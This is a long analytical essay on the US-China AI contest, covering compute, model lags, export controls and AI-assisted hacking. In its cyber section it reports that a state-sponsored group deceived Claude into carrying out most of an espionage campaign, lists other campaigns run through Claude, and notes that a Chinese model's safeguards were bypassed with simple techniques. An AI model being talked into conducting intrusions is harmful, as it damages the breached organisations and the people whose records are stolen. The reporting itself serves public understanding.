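Chinese AI developers are in a similar contest, though not in a war. They have less total compute than American developers and trail them by several months in AI capability, but they match or beat them at some tasks and usually charge less. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that debuted first in a public ranking for web design, above every American model. Moonshot's main Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

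### China's share of the world's compute

Estimates of China's share run from about 5% to 14%, mainly because they count different chips. The 10% in Epoch AI's survey is the share located in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by owner instead and finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. For China, that count covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese makers, and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

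ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates each of these sources separately. The table shows their running total as a share of the world's compute, which is about 20 million H100-equivalents.

| What the count includes | Running total | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Legally imported chips and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| Plus other Chinese makers' chips | 1.36 million | 6.8% |
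| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9.1% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

The first row is close to Epoch AI's count by owner, and the third is close to its count by location. The chips in the last row are mostly in Southeast Asia, so they are assigned to other countries in a count by location. The match is partly luck, because the totals are very uncertain. ChinaTalk gives a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents for everything China can use, and smuggling is especially hard to measure. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, almost 50% more than ChinaTalk's 452,000. One clue to smuggling is that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

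China's share has probably fallen since then. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Adding both companies' expected 2026 output to the totals for the end of 2025 lowers the share in the first row from 5.8% to about 4.6%. Counting the chips that Broadcom makes for Google would lower it further. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, more than twice Huawei's output for the whole year. New imports or smuggling could offset some of the fall.

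Chinese compute is also less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Colossus 2 would then have nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which may be as much compute as all the chips in the first row of the table.

### How far behind the models are

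According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months through the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The US government has estimated a lag of eight months, while Stanford University's AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models' scores at 2.7%. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China's models at parity with those of a group of rich countries it calls the G7+, but describes those countries as dominant in chips and cloud computing.

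A model can trail by many months and still score only slightly lower, because the size of the difference depends on the scale. The Stanford figure compares ratings based on users' votes between pairs of answers. On that scale, 2.7% is about 40 points, so users prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. They ask mostly everyday questions, and a model from last winter can answer many of those almost as well as a new one.

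Epoch AI's index tries to avoid this problem by combining many benchmarks. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each model has a single level of ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, a, which is how steeply scores rise with ability. In the usual form of such models, the expected score is

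score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Kimi K3 has an ability of 157.3 on this scale, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, has 162.5. If the slope is 0.2, K3 would score 97% and Fable 5 would score 99% on an easy test with a difficulty of 140. On a hard test with a difficulty of 175, the same gap in ability would result in scores of 2.8% for K3 and 7.6% for Fable 5, which is 2.7 times as high.

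K3 scores 5 points below Fable 5, which is about a seventh of the 36 points the best score gained in the three years between the original GPT-4, from March 2023, and Fable 5. This comparison makes more sense than percentages of the index, which are meaningless because its zero point is arbitrary. K3's score is 97% of Fable 5's, but by that logic the original GPT-4, at 126, would be 78% as capable as Fable 5.

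### Why Epoch AI reports four months and not seven

Nearly all of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, and by an average of 8 points, between January and late May 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 8 points should be worth about seven months (8 / 14 × 12 = 6.9).

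Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. The scores are uncertain, often by two or three points either way, so Epoch AI re-estimates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as having matched an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples, even if the closed model is probably better. If the rule required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the lag would be six months.

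Uneven progress may explain the remaining month. The best score rose by 6.6 points between 11 December 2025 and 23 April 2026, or about 18 points a year. At that rate, an 8-point gap equals just over five months of progress.

On the same scores, China's K3 was 4.4 months behind the best American model when it came out on 16 July. American models had first passed its level on 5 March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. By 1 September no Chinese model in the data had beaten K3, and the lag had grown to almost six months. A follower's lag grows every day until its next release, so measuring it on launch day understates the usual lag. American companies have released stronger models since the summer, and there is no sign that the gap has closed. In cyber capabilities, open-weight models trail by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

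These lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and the follower may take longer than that to reach the leader's current level. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April. scaling01 estimates the model's score at 161 and projects that Chinese models will reach that level in March 2027, 11 months later. The projection extends a straight trend line, so a single strong release could make it wrong.

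### Ahead at some tasks, behind at others

K3's lead in web design is a local advantage. K3 also ties with Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run efficiently, which is useful for a company short of chips. But in advanced mathematics it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old.

K3 looks better in Moonshot's own results, where it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot chose the benchmarks. Of the 35, 24 test vision or agentic ability, and none seriously tests pure mathematics or very long texts. On another popular index, which heavily weights agents and short coding tasks, scaling01 puts K3 only about a month and a half behind.

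Public benchmarks can also exaggerate lagging developers' progress. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones.

### Training with less compute

Chinese developers save compute partly by using only a small part of a model at a time. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sections, called experts, and sends each token (a word or part of a word) through a few of them. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, applies this to LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion of them for each token. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Since Meituan trained the model on 35 trillion tokens, the total is

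6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Cunningham estimates that training Moonshot's K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the threshold in President Biden's executive order, although Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much data it used. If every parameter had been active, the total would have been 33 times as large.

American developers can build their models this way too, so the technique doesn't close the gap by itself. But a follower can also learn from what the leader has already done. DeepSeek didn't have to spend compute testing all the ideas that OpenAI tried and abandoned. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2 took about a sixteenth as much compute to train as OpenAI's GPT-5, and came within 4 points of its score four months later. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

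### Distillation

A follower can also use the leader's model for distillation, which means asking the stronger model a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This costs much less than building a frontier model. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of answers would cost $250,000. The follower can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's answers.

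Anthropic has repeatedly said that it traced distillation to Chinese developers, but nobody outside those companies knows how much it helped them. scaling01 notes that Moonshot and Z.ai have improved faster than American developers on one index since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute, and considers distillation one possible cause. Other possible causes include optimising for public tests and the general advantage of following. Choosing the two fastest-improving Chinese developers also biases the comparison.

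Distillation works only on models the follower can use, so a leader can slow it by limiting access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a company that withholds its best model gives up revenue from it.

### Open weights and low prices

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. This partly makes up for a shortage of chips, because anyone who downloads a model also supplies the hardware to run it. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that most of DeepSeek's tokens still come from Western hardware.

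Fortune (2026) attributes the strategy to tighter capital, scarce compute and less profit to be made at home. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a report for the US Congress, leaves open whether Chinese developers prefer this approach or had no choice. It describes them as trying to win through widespread use and constant improvement instead of one breakthrough model. State support has also played a substantial part, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, although it is not guaranteed to continue.

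Use of Chinese models has grown quickly. Their share of usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can switch between many models, rose from about 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, according to Bloomberg figures cited by the Finnish investment firm Evli. Revenue has grown more slowly. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion in July 2026 and OpenAI's was $40 billion in August, though the two companies use different accounting rules. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much as those two, which would be roughly $10 billion a year.

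Low prices can explain how both figures are possible. If Chinese models handled 48% of tokens at a tenth of the American price, they would bring in about 8% of the revenue. OpenRouter also isn't representative, because its users are unusually willing to switch models, and large companies often buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

### The home market

Chinese developers don't have to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic at home, because China blocks ChatGPT and neither American company offers its models there. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 172 million monthly users by December 2025, according to Caixin Global (2025). ByteDance could promote it through Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and connect it to online shopping.

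This protection brings in users but not much money. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that chatbots and other text services earn little in China, that video generation is the main exception, and that growth depends increasingly on foreign customers. Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money* adds that Chinese developers rely on income from cloud services and custom projects for businesses, while foreign developers rely on subscriptions and direct sales of access to their models.

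Competition among Chinese companies is also intense. Several well-known start-ups have given up on building their own large models. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan, more than 12 times its revenue of 191 million.

### What Huawei's chips can and can't do

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Its newest, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, and about a seventh as many as Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach 17.5 to 1 in 2027.

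The gap is much smaller for inference. To generate each token, a chip must read the model's active parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. If each token requires reading 40 gigabytes, the better version of the Ascend 950 can generate at most 100 tokens a second for a single user, because its memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second. A B300 can generate at most 200. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for the Ascend and $40,000 for the B300, the two chips are equally good value for this kind of work.

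Training involves far more calculation than inference, and thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so one slow or broken chip can hold up the rest. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three Huawei Ascend 950s in inference and of eight to ten in training. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

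Chinese developers have since made progress in training models on domestic chips. Meituan says it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips, which Cunningham considers technically plausible. But LongCat performs at the level of smaller American models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to save their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

Huawei also can't make enough chips, because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but that only about 240,000 of them will contain Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million will use a slower type, and most of the rest will depend on a stockpile of foreign memory that should run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through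 2028.

### What scarce compute still limits

The first limit is on experiments, because a developer has to test designs and data before the final training run. That run may take only a fifth of the total compute that goes into a model. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of the better Huawei Ascend 950s would need about 49 days for a run the size of K3's, while 50,000 Nvidia GB300s could theoretically do it in five. At those speeds, a developer with the Nvidia chips could try about ten variants in the time its rival takes to try one. The 50,000 Huawei chips would also be almost a sixth of all the chips of that type that Epoch AI expects the company to make this year.

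Serving many users also takes a lot of chips. According to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that these chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if DeepSeek mostly used its smaller model, compared with demand of 3 to 10 trillion. So DeepSeek probably has enough chips for its current customers. But ByteDance's Doubao was processing more than 50 trillion tokens a day in December 2025. At the same rate per chip, that would take 47,000 to 73,000 chips, though ByteDance's models may need more or less compute than DeepSeek's.

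Scarce compute also limits revenue, which limits how much compute a developer can buy. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* finds that compute is the largest cost at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, the three companies with good data. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. China's six leading AI firms earn about that much in a year. Moonshot's latest funding round of $3.5 billion would have covered about a month of Anthropic's spending. Whether this feedback can make a lead permanent depends on assumptions stated in formal models of AI races.

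### The argument over American export controls

The United States has banned sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, and the US government later restricted those too. On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the best chip previously approved.

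The case for strict controls is that compute is the one input in which the United States is clearly ahead. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity. Three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make in any year until at least 2028. They would also roughly equal ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute available to China at the end of 2025, including rented chips.

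Sales seem to have been far smaller. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China and reports that it then moved production capacity to newer chips. The institute argues that each exported H200 deprives the United States of more compute than China gains, because factories could have used the same capacity to make better chips. By a rough calculation, Nvidia's average chip in 2026 delivers almost four H100-equivalents and uses about twice as much silicon as an H200, so the United States would lose about two units of compute for every one that China gained. This holds only while factories are running at full capacity.

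Critics reply that the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of new AI compute in China, at least on paper. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and have begun to train them. Once developers adapt their software to Huawei's chips, Huawei can find and fix weaknesses faster, which attracts more developers. The Asia Society argues that adaptation has become routine in China, so tighter controls now achieve less while costing American companies revenue.

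Huawei already sells about as many chips as it can make, so selling H200s in China would mostly add to the country's supply. Those sales could slow Huawei down if it lacked customers, but it lacks parts instead. The controls have given Huawei a captive market, while separate restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines keep it from meeting demand. China's government can also protect Huawei by refusing American chips, as it did with an earlier Nvidia chip, though McGuire considers that a negotiating tactic. The argument that the controls encourage Chinese substitutes is stronger in the long run, because the software and factories China is building now could outlast the shortage.

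The controls also allow Chinese companies to rent restricted chips abroad, and these rented chips make up over a third of ChinaTalk's total. ChinaTalk doubts that they are much use for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data from China. That reason seems weak, since the chips in a training run mostly communicate with each other inside the data centre. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

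The controls have probably kept Chinese developers several months further behind than they would otherwise be, and made their models more expensive to train and run. Chinese developers have still built competitive models, and Cunningham expects that the controls will increasingly affect how Chinese models are designed more than whether China can build them.

### China's proposed controls

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply to installing restricted models on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use those models through apps and websites. The American controls also leave remote use open. Anything already public would be exempt from the Chinese controls, and licences would be easier to get for open-source releases than for other exports.

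The commerce ministry says most AI technology can still be exported freely. But licensing would give the government some say over future releases, which could weaken the open-weight strategy. A foreign company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it but would be less certain of getting the next version. The proposal also suggests China's government now thinks its developers have technology worth protecting.

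### What open weights do to smaller developers

Free Chinese models put more pressure on the smaller Western developers than on the leaders. The French company Mistral released Medium 3.5 in April 2026. It scored 142.5 on Epoch AI's index, while Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released with open weights three weeks earlier, scored 150.9. Frontier models take about seven months to improve by that much, so a customer would need a reason other than performance to choose Mistral, such as wanting to keep its data in Europe or distrusting Chinese software. In late 2025, according to Epoch AI, Mistral and the Chinese start-ups were each earning less than $1 billion a year.

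Owning a lot of compute doesn't guarantee a lead. In the scores available on 1 September, Moonshot's K3 was slightly ahead of the best models from xAI and Meta and about level with Google's. Only OpenAI and Anthropic were clearly ahead. Google owns around a quarter of the world's AI compute, though it rents much of that to others, and it has since released a stronger model.

Open weights are mostly good for companies that build products on models. These companies can adapt a strong model to their own needs without paying for its training, and they have an alternative if an American supplier raises its prices. Stanford HAI warns that adopting Chinese models could also make other countries more dependent on China.

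The leaders can still charge a premium for whatever free models can't yet do. If the lag is about five months, OpenAI or Anthropic has about five months to sell each new level of ability before customers can download something similar. Their revenue suggests that many customers will pay for this earlier access. So the two sides partly sell to different markets, and Chinese developers can survive without catching up. That probably prolongs the rivalry, although the companies with the heaviest losses will still need investors or the state to keep funding them.

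## Cyber operations: how long a lead in AI hacking lasts

A five-month lead lets an AI company charge higher prices for five months. In hacking, it also gives defenders five months to repair their software before attackers can use an equally good model. Good hacking requires the most capable models, while AI in a drone can run on a cheap chip, so the leader should gain more in hacking than on the battlefield. The lagging actors are states, criminal groups and individuals who trail American companies in AI capability, and some also have far less money and staff than their targets. AI attack tools may still help them more than AI defence helps the stronger side.

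A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its designers meant to prevent. An exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw, and a patch is an update that removes it.

### Attackers who rent the leader's models

The first attempts at AI hacking were clumsy. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that APT28, a Russian state hacking group, had used malware that relied on an open-weight Alibaba model to write some of its code. People still scripted all the important steps. A researcher at MITRE, an American non-profit, called the operation "fairly primitive", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*.

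Two months later Anthropic detected a much more ambitious campaign, which it described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A Chinese state-sponsored group had persuaded Claude that it was working for a security company. Claude then carried out 80–90% of the operation by itself, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that it breached a few of them.

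Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Who used Claude | Scale | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Russian state-linked spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Email from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority |
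| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data from a company, and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Many companies, including about 200 customers of one software supplier | More than a terabyte of data from one technology company alone |
| One French-speaking activist | European parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 records, some with people's political opinions |

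These attackers all used versions of Claude that anyone could buy, not Anthropic's strongest models. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on access stolen from paying customers. An attacker who is far behind in building AI can therefore be only slightly behind in using it.

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. That conclusion fits the students and the activist better than the spies. The company links the Russian operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments blame for breaking into American agencies in 2020, long before language models could help. For a group like that, AI mainly increases how much each person can do. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and can see only its own customers, so we can't tell from its report how common such attacks are or how many use open-weight models.

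The Russian spies may also have affected the war in Ukraine. They stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. Ukrainian companies encrypt software like this to slow copying, and a theft could remove that delay. It isn't publicly known whether Russia has built anything from the kit.

### The head start of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten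 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody was defending the network, and no alarm would have stopped the attack, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software first. They found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla alone found 271 in an early version of its Firefox browser, according to Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance*.

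In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was two or three months ahead. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was short, because by July OpenAI had released GPT-5.6. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that GPT-5.6 beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits.

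In June Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners, while the public got Fable 5, which passes hacking requests to an older, weaker model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, because Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk.

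This lets two companies decide who can defend themselves early. Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, object that a for-profit company shouldn't make that choice for a democratic society. This is a good objection, but it doesn't show what a better decision would have been. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April would have given it to attackers at the same time as defenders.

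### How Jack Clark's forecast turned out

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in April 2026 that other companies would have similar systems "in a few months" and that open-weight models from China would follow "a year to a year and a half later" (Washington Technology, *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says*, 2026). Counting from the day he spoke, the Chinese models would arrive between April and October 2027.

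An open-weight model took about five months to come close to Mythos at producing working exploits. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August for selected security partners only, and had released its weights openly by mid-September. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. A gap that small hardly matters to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 20 of them would succeed at least once 92% of the time with GLM-5.3 and 95% of the time with Mythos.

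Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting unguarded models as dangerous. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, which means that in August it roughly matched the leading American systems of April.

It's less clear that GLM-5.3 has caught up on longer attacks. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. So Clark's forecast was at least seven months too late for building exploits, but it may still hold for taking over whole networks.

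Others were surprised too. In July the technology chief of Semgrep, a code-security company, told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at building exploits. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, was more accurate in predicting a Chinese equivalent of Mythos before the first quarter of 2027.

Z.ai came close in hacking partly because it focused on that skill. It let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities, though Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered its score. A lab that trails by most of a year in general ability can evidently trail by much less in hacking.

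The lag was shrinking even before GLM-5.3. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The difference in ability didn't necessarily shrink. AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber ability doubled every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A lag of 6 to 10 months at the older pace left the leader 1.7 to 2.4 times as capable as the follower, while a lag of 4 to 7 months at the newer pace leaves it 1.8 to 2.8 times as capable.

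For defenders, though, the length of the lead in months matters more than the ratio. An attacker with last spring's best model can use any flaw that model can find, however good the leader's newest model is. The safeguards on GLM-5.3 offer little protection, since Fasano and colleagues bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. AISI also notes that anyone who has a model's weights can often remove such safeguards.

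### One flaw against a search of everything

The usual argument that attackers have the advantage is that an attacker needs only one flaw, while the defender has to fix them all. Suppose a program has 100 usable flaws and an attacker's model has a 5% chance of finding each one. The attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If the defender has already fixed 90 of them, the attacker still has a 40% chance of finding at least one of the other 10, and this chance falls to 5% only when one flaw is left.

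That calculation assumes the two sides find flaws independently. If they use similar models, they'll tend to find the same ones. A defender who searches first with the stronger model may remove nearly all the flaws the attacker's model can find, even if ten flaws remain in the program. This is the best argument for a head start like Glasswing. The defender also has the source code, can search it before releasing the program, and can protect millions of users with one patch. As RAND argues, AI may also help programmers write code with fewer flaws.

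Open-weight models also help with this search. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest in finding holes in the networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. The experts Metz interviewed expect more attacks soon and better defence later.

But searching code for flaws doesn't help when the attacker has a password. Most of the ShinyHunters break-ins that Anthropic describes began with stolen login details, and the Russian spies relied heavily on deceiving people, so better code would have prevented few of these attacks. A defender who finds a flaw also has to write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything else and get everybody to install it, while an attacker can exploit the flaw without anyone's cooperation.

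### Finding flaws and fixing them

Repairs lagged far behind discoveries at first. In April, 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. The model was new, so software maintainers had had little time to respond, and Anthropic had disclosed only a fraction of the flaws.

A large software company can work quickly because it has thousands of engineers and can send updates straight to its customers' computers. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may get dozens of AI-written reports and have only evenings to read them.

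OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They also wrote that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that had built up for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Some of the signatories sell the models that attackers and defenders would use, so they have an interest in this advice. But if anything, the warning came late, because anyone could download GLM-5.3 by mid-September.

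### Weaknesses in the mathematics

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first. The companies haven't named the algorithms or published their methods, and they say there is no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics in order to resist quantum computers.

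Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a smaller example from July, when Mythos Preview helped find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. Nobody used HAWK yet, so its designers could withdraw it, but the December findings concern algorithms already in use. The US National Security Agency (NSA) called such discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

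So far only the leaders have this advantage, and it may last longer than their lead in exploits. Chinese models have been weaker in advanced mathematics than in programming, and the companies used models that outsiders cannot copy or query. But two companies independently found weaknesses within months, and every rival now knows there are weaknesses to find. If the usual lag of 4 to 7 months applied from the announcement, others would catch up between April and July 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of that year, so they would have little time to spare.

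The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend this research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that the companies appear to be continuing, on the grounds that a pause wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. A pause would also give up time that defenders could use. But a spy could steal any discovery the companies keep secret. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that both companies are at or just below the third of five levels on RAND's security scale. That is enough to stop ordinary criminals but not a foreign intelligence service, so the lead could end suddenly.

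### Why short leads keep the rivalry going

Chinese security companies took Mythos as a reason to hurry. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of Qihoo 360, compared it to a nuclear weapon and said China needed an equivalent deterrent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*. Zhou said his company's tool had already found 3,432 vulnerabilities, but outsiders can't check that claim.

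The comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading because revealing an exploit gives the enemy a chance to patch the flaw, while a missile still works after the enemy has seen it. Each side therefore has to keep its best attacks secret, and neither can tell how strong the other is. This makes Fearon's problem of uncertain strength unusually hard to solve. The United States and China also use much of the same software, so an American patch can disable a Chinese exploit that no one in Washington knew existed.

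None of the disclosed campaigns has visibly changed the outcome of a war. They gave states more information about their rivals and gave both sides a reason to keep spending. A lead of four to seven months can frighten the side without it, but is too short to settle the contest.

### Countries that can't patch quickly

A head start in AI hacking helps defenders only if they use it to fix their computers. Suppose two governments each have 10,000 computers with the same flaw, and a patch comes out five months before attackers get a model that can exploit it. One government updates half of its remaining vulnerable computers every month, and has about 310 left when the attacks begin. The other updates half every four months, and has about 4,200 left. An attacker may need only one vulnerable computer, but 310 are few enough for the first government to isolate or monitor.

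The second government loses from faster discovery even if it has no powerful enemies. Attackers can learn from each patch where the flaw is, and AI shortens the time they need to exploit it. The government bodies in North Africa and Southeast Asia that lost citizens' records weren't the most obvious targets for Russian spies or Chinese students. AI makes it worthwhile to attack organisations that once didn't justify a skilled hacker's time. Weaker actors may therefore gain a great deal from AI attack tools, but mostly against other weak actors, while the best-defended companies and states gain more from AI defence.

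Slow countries' main obstacle is a lack of technicians, and of replacements for equipment whose makers no longer issue patches, rather than the cost of AI. AISI found that on tasks both models could solve reliably, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A small country can afford to search its own code with an open-weight model. It also can't lose access to a model it has downloaded, whereas in June Anthropic cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a US government order that has since been lifted.

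It makes sense for a country with few technicians to first patch the flaws that attackers are already exploiting. This still leaves it exposed to attacks that nobody has noticed yet. It can reduce that risk by taking old systems off the public internet and moving others to large cloud providers, which patch for all their customers at once. Most of those providers are American or Chinese, so the country would be safer from criminals but more dependent on one of the two rivals.

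Weaknesses in cryptography will be harder to fix, because moving to a new standard can mean replacing bank cards, passports and industrial equipment as well as software. If the weaknesses affect encryption, and not just digital signatures, a rival could also record the messages of a country that is slow to switch and read them once it has learned how, even if the country has updated its systems by then.

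## Formal models of a race between a leader and a follower

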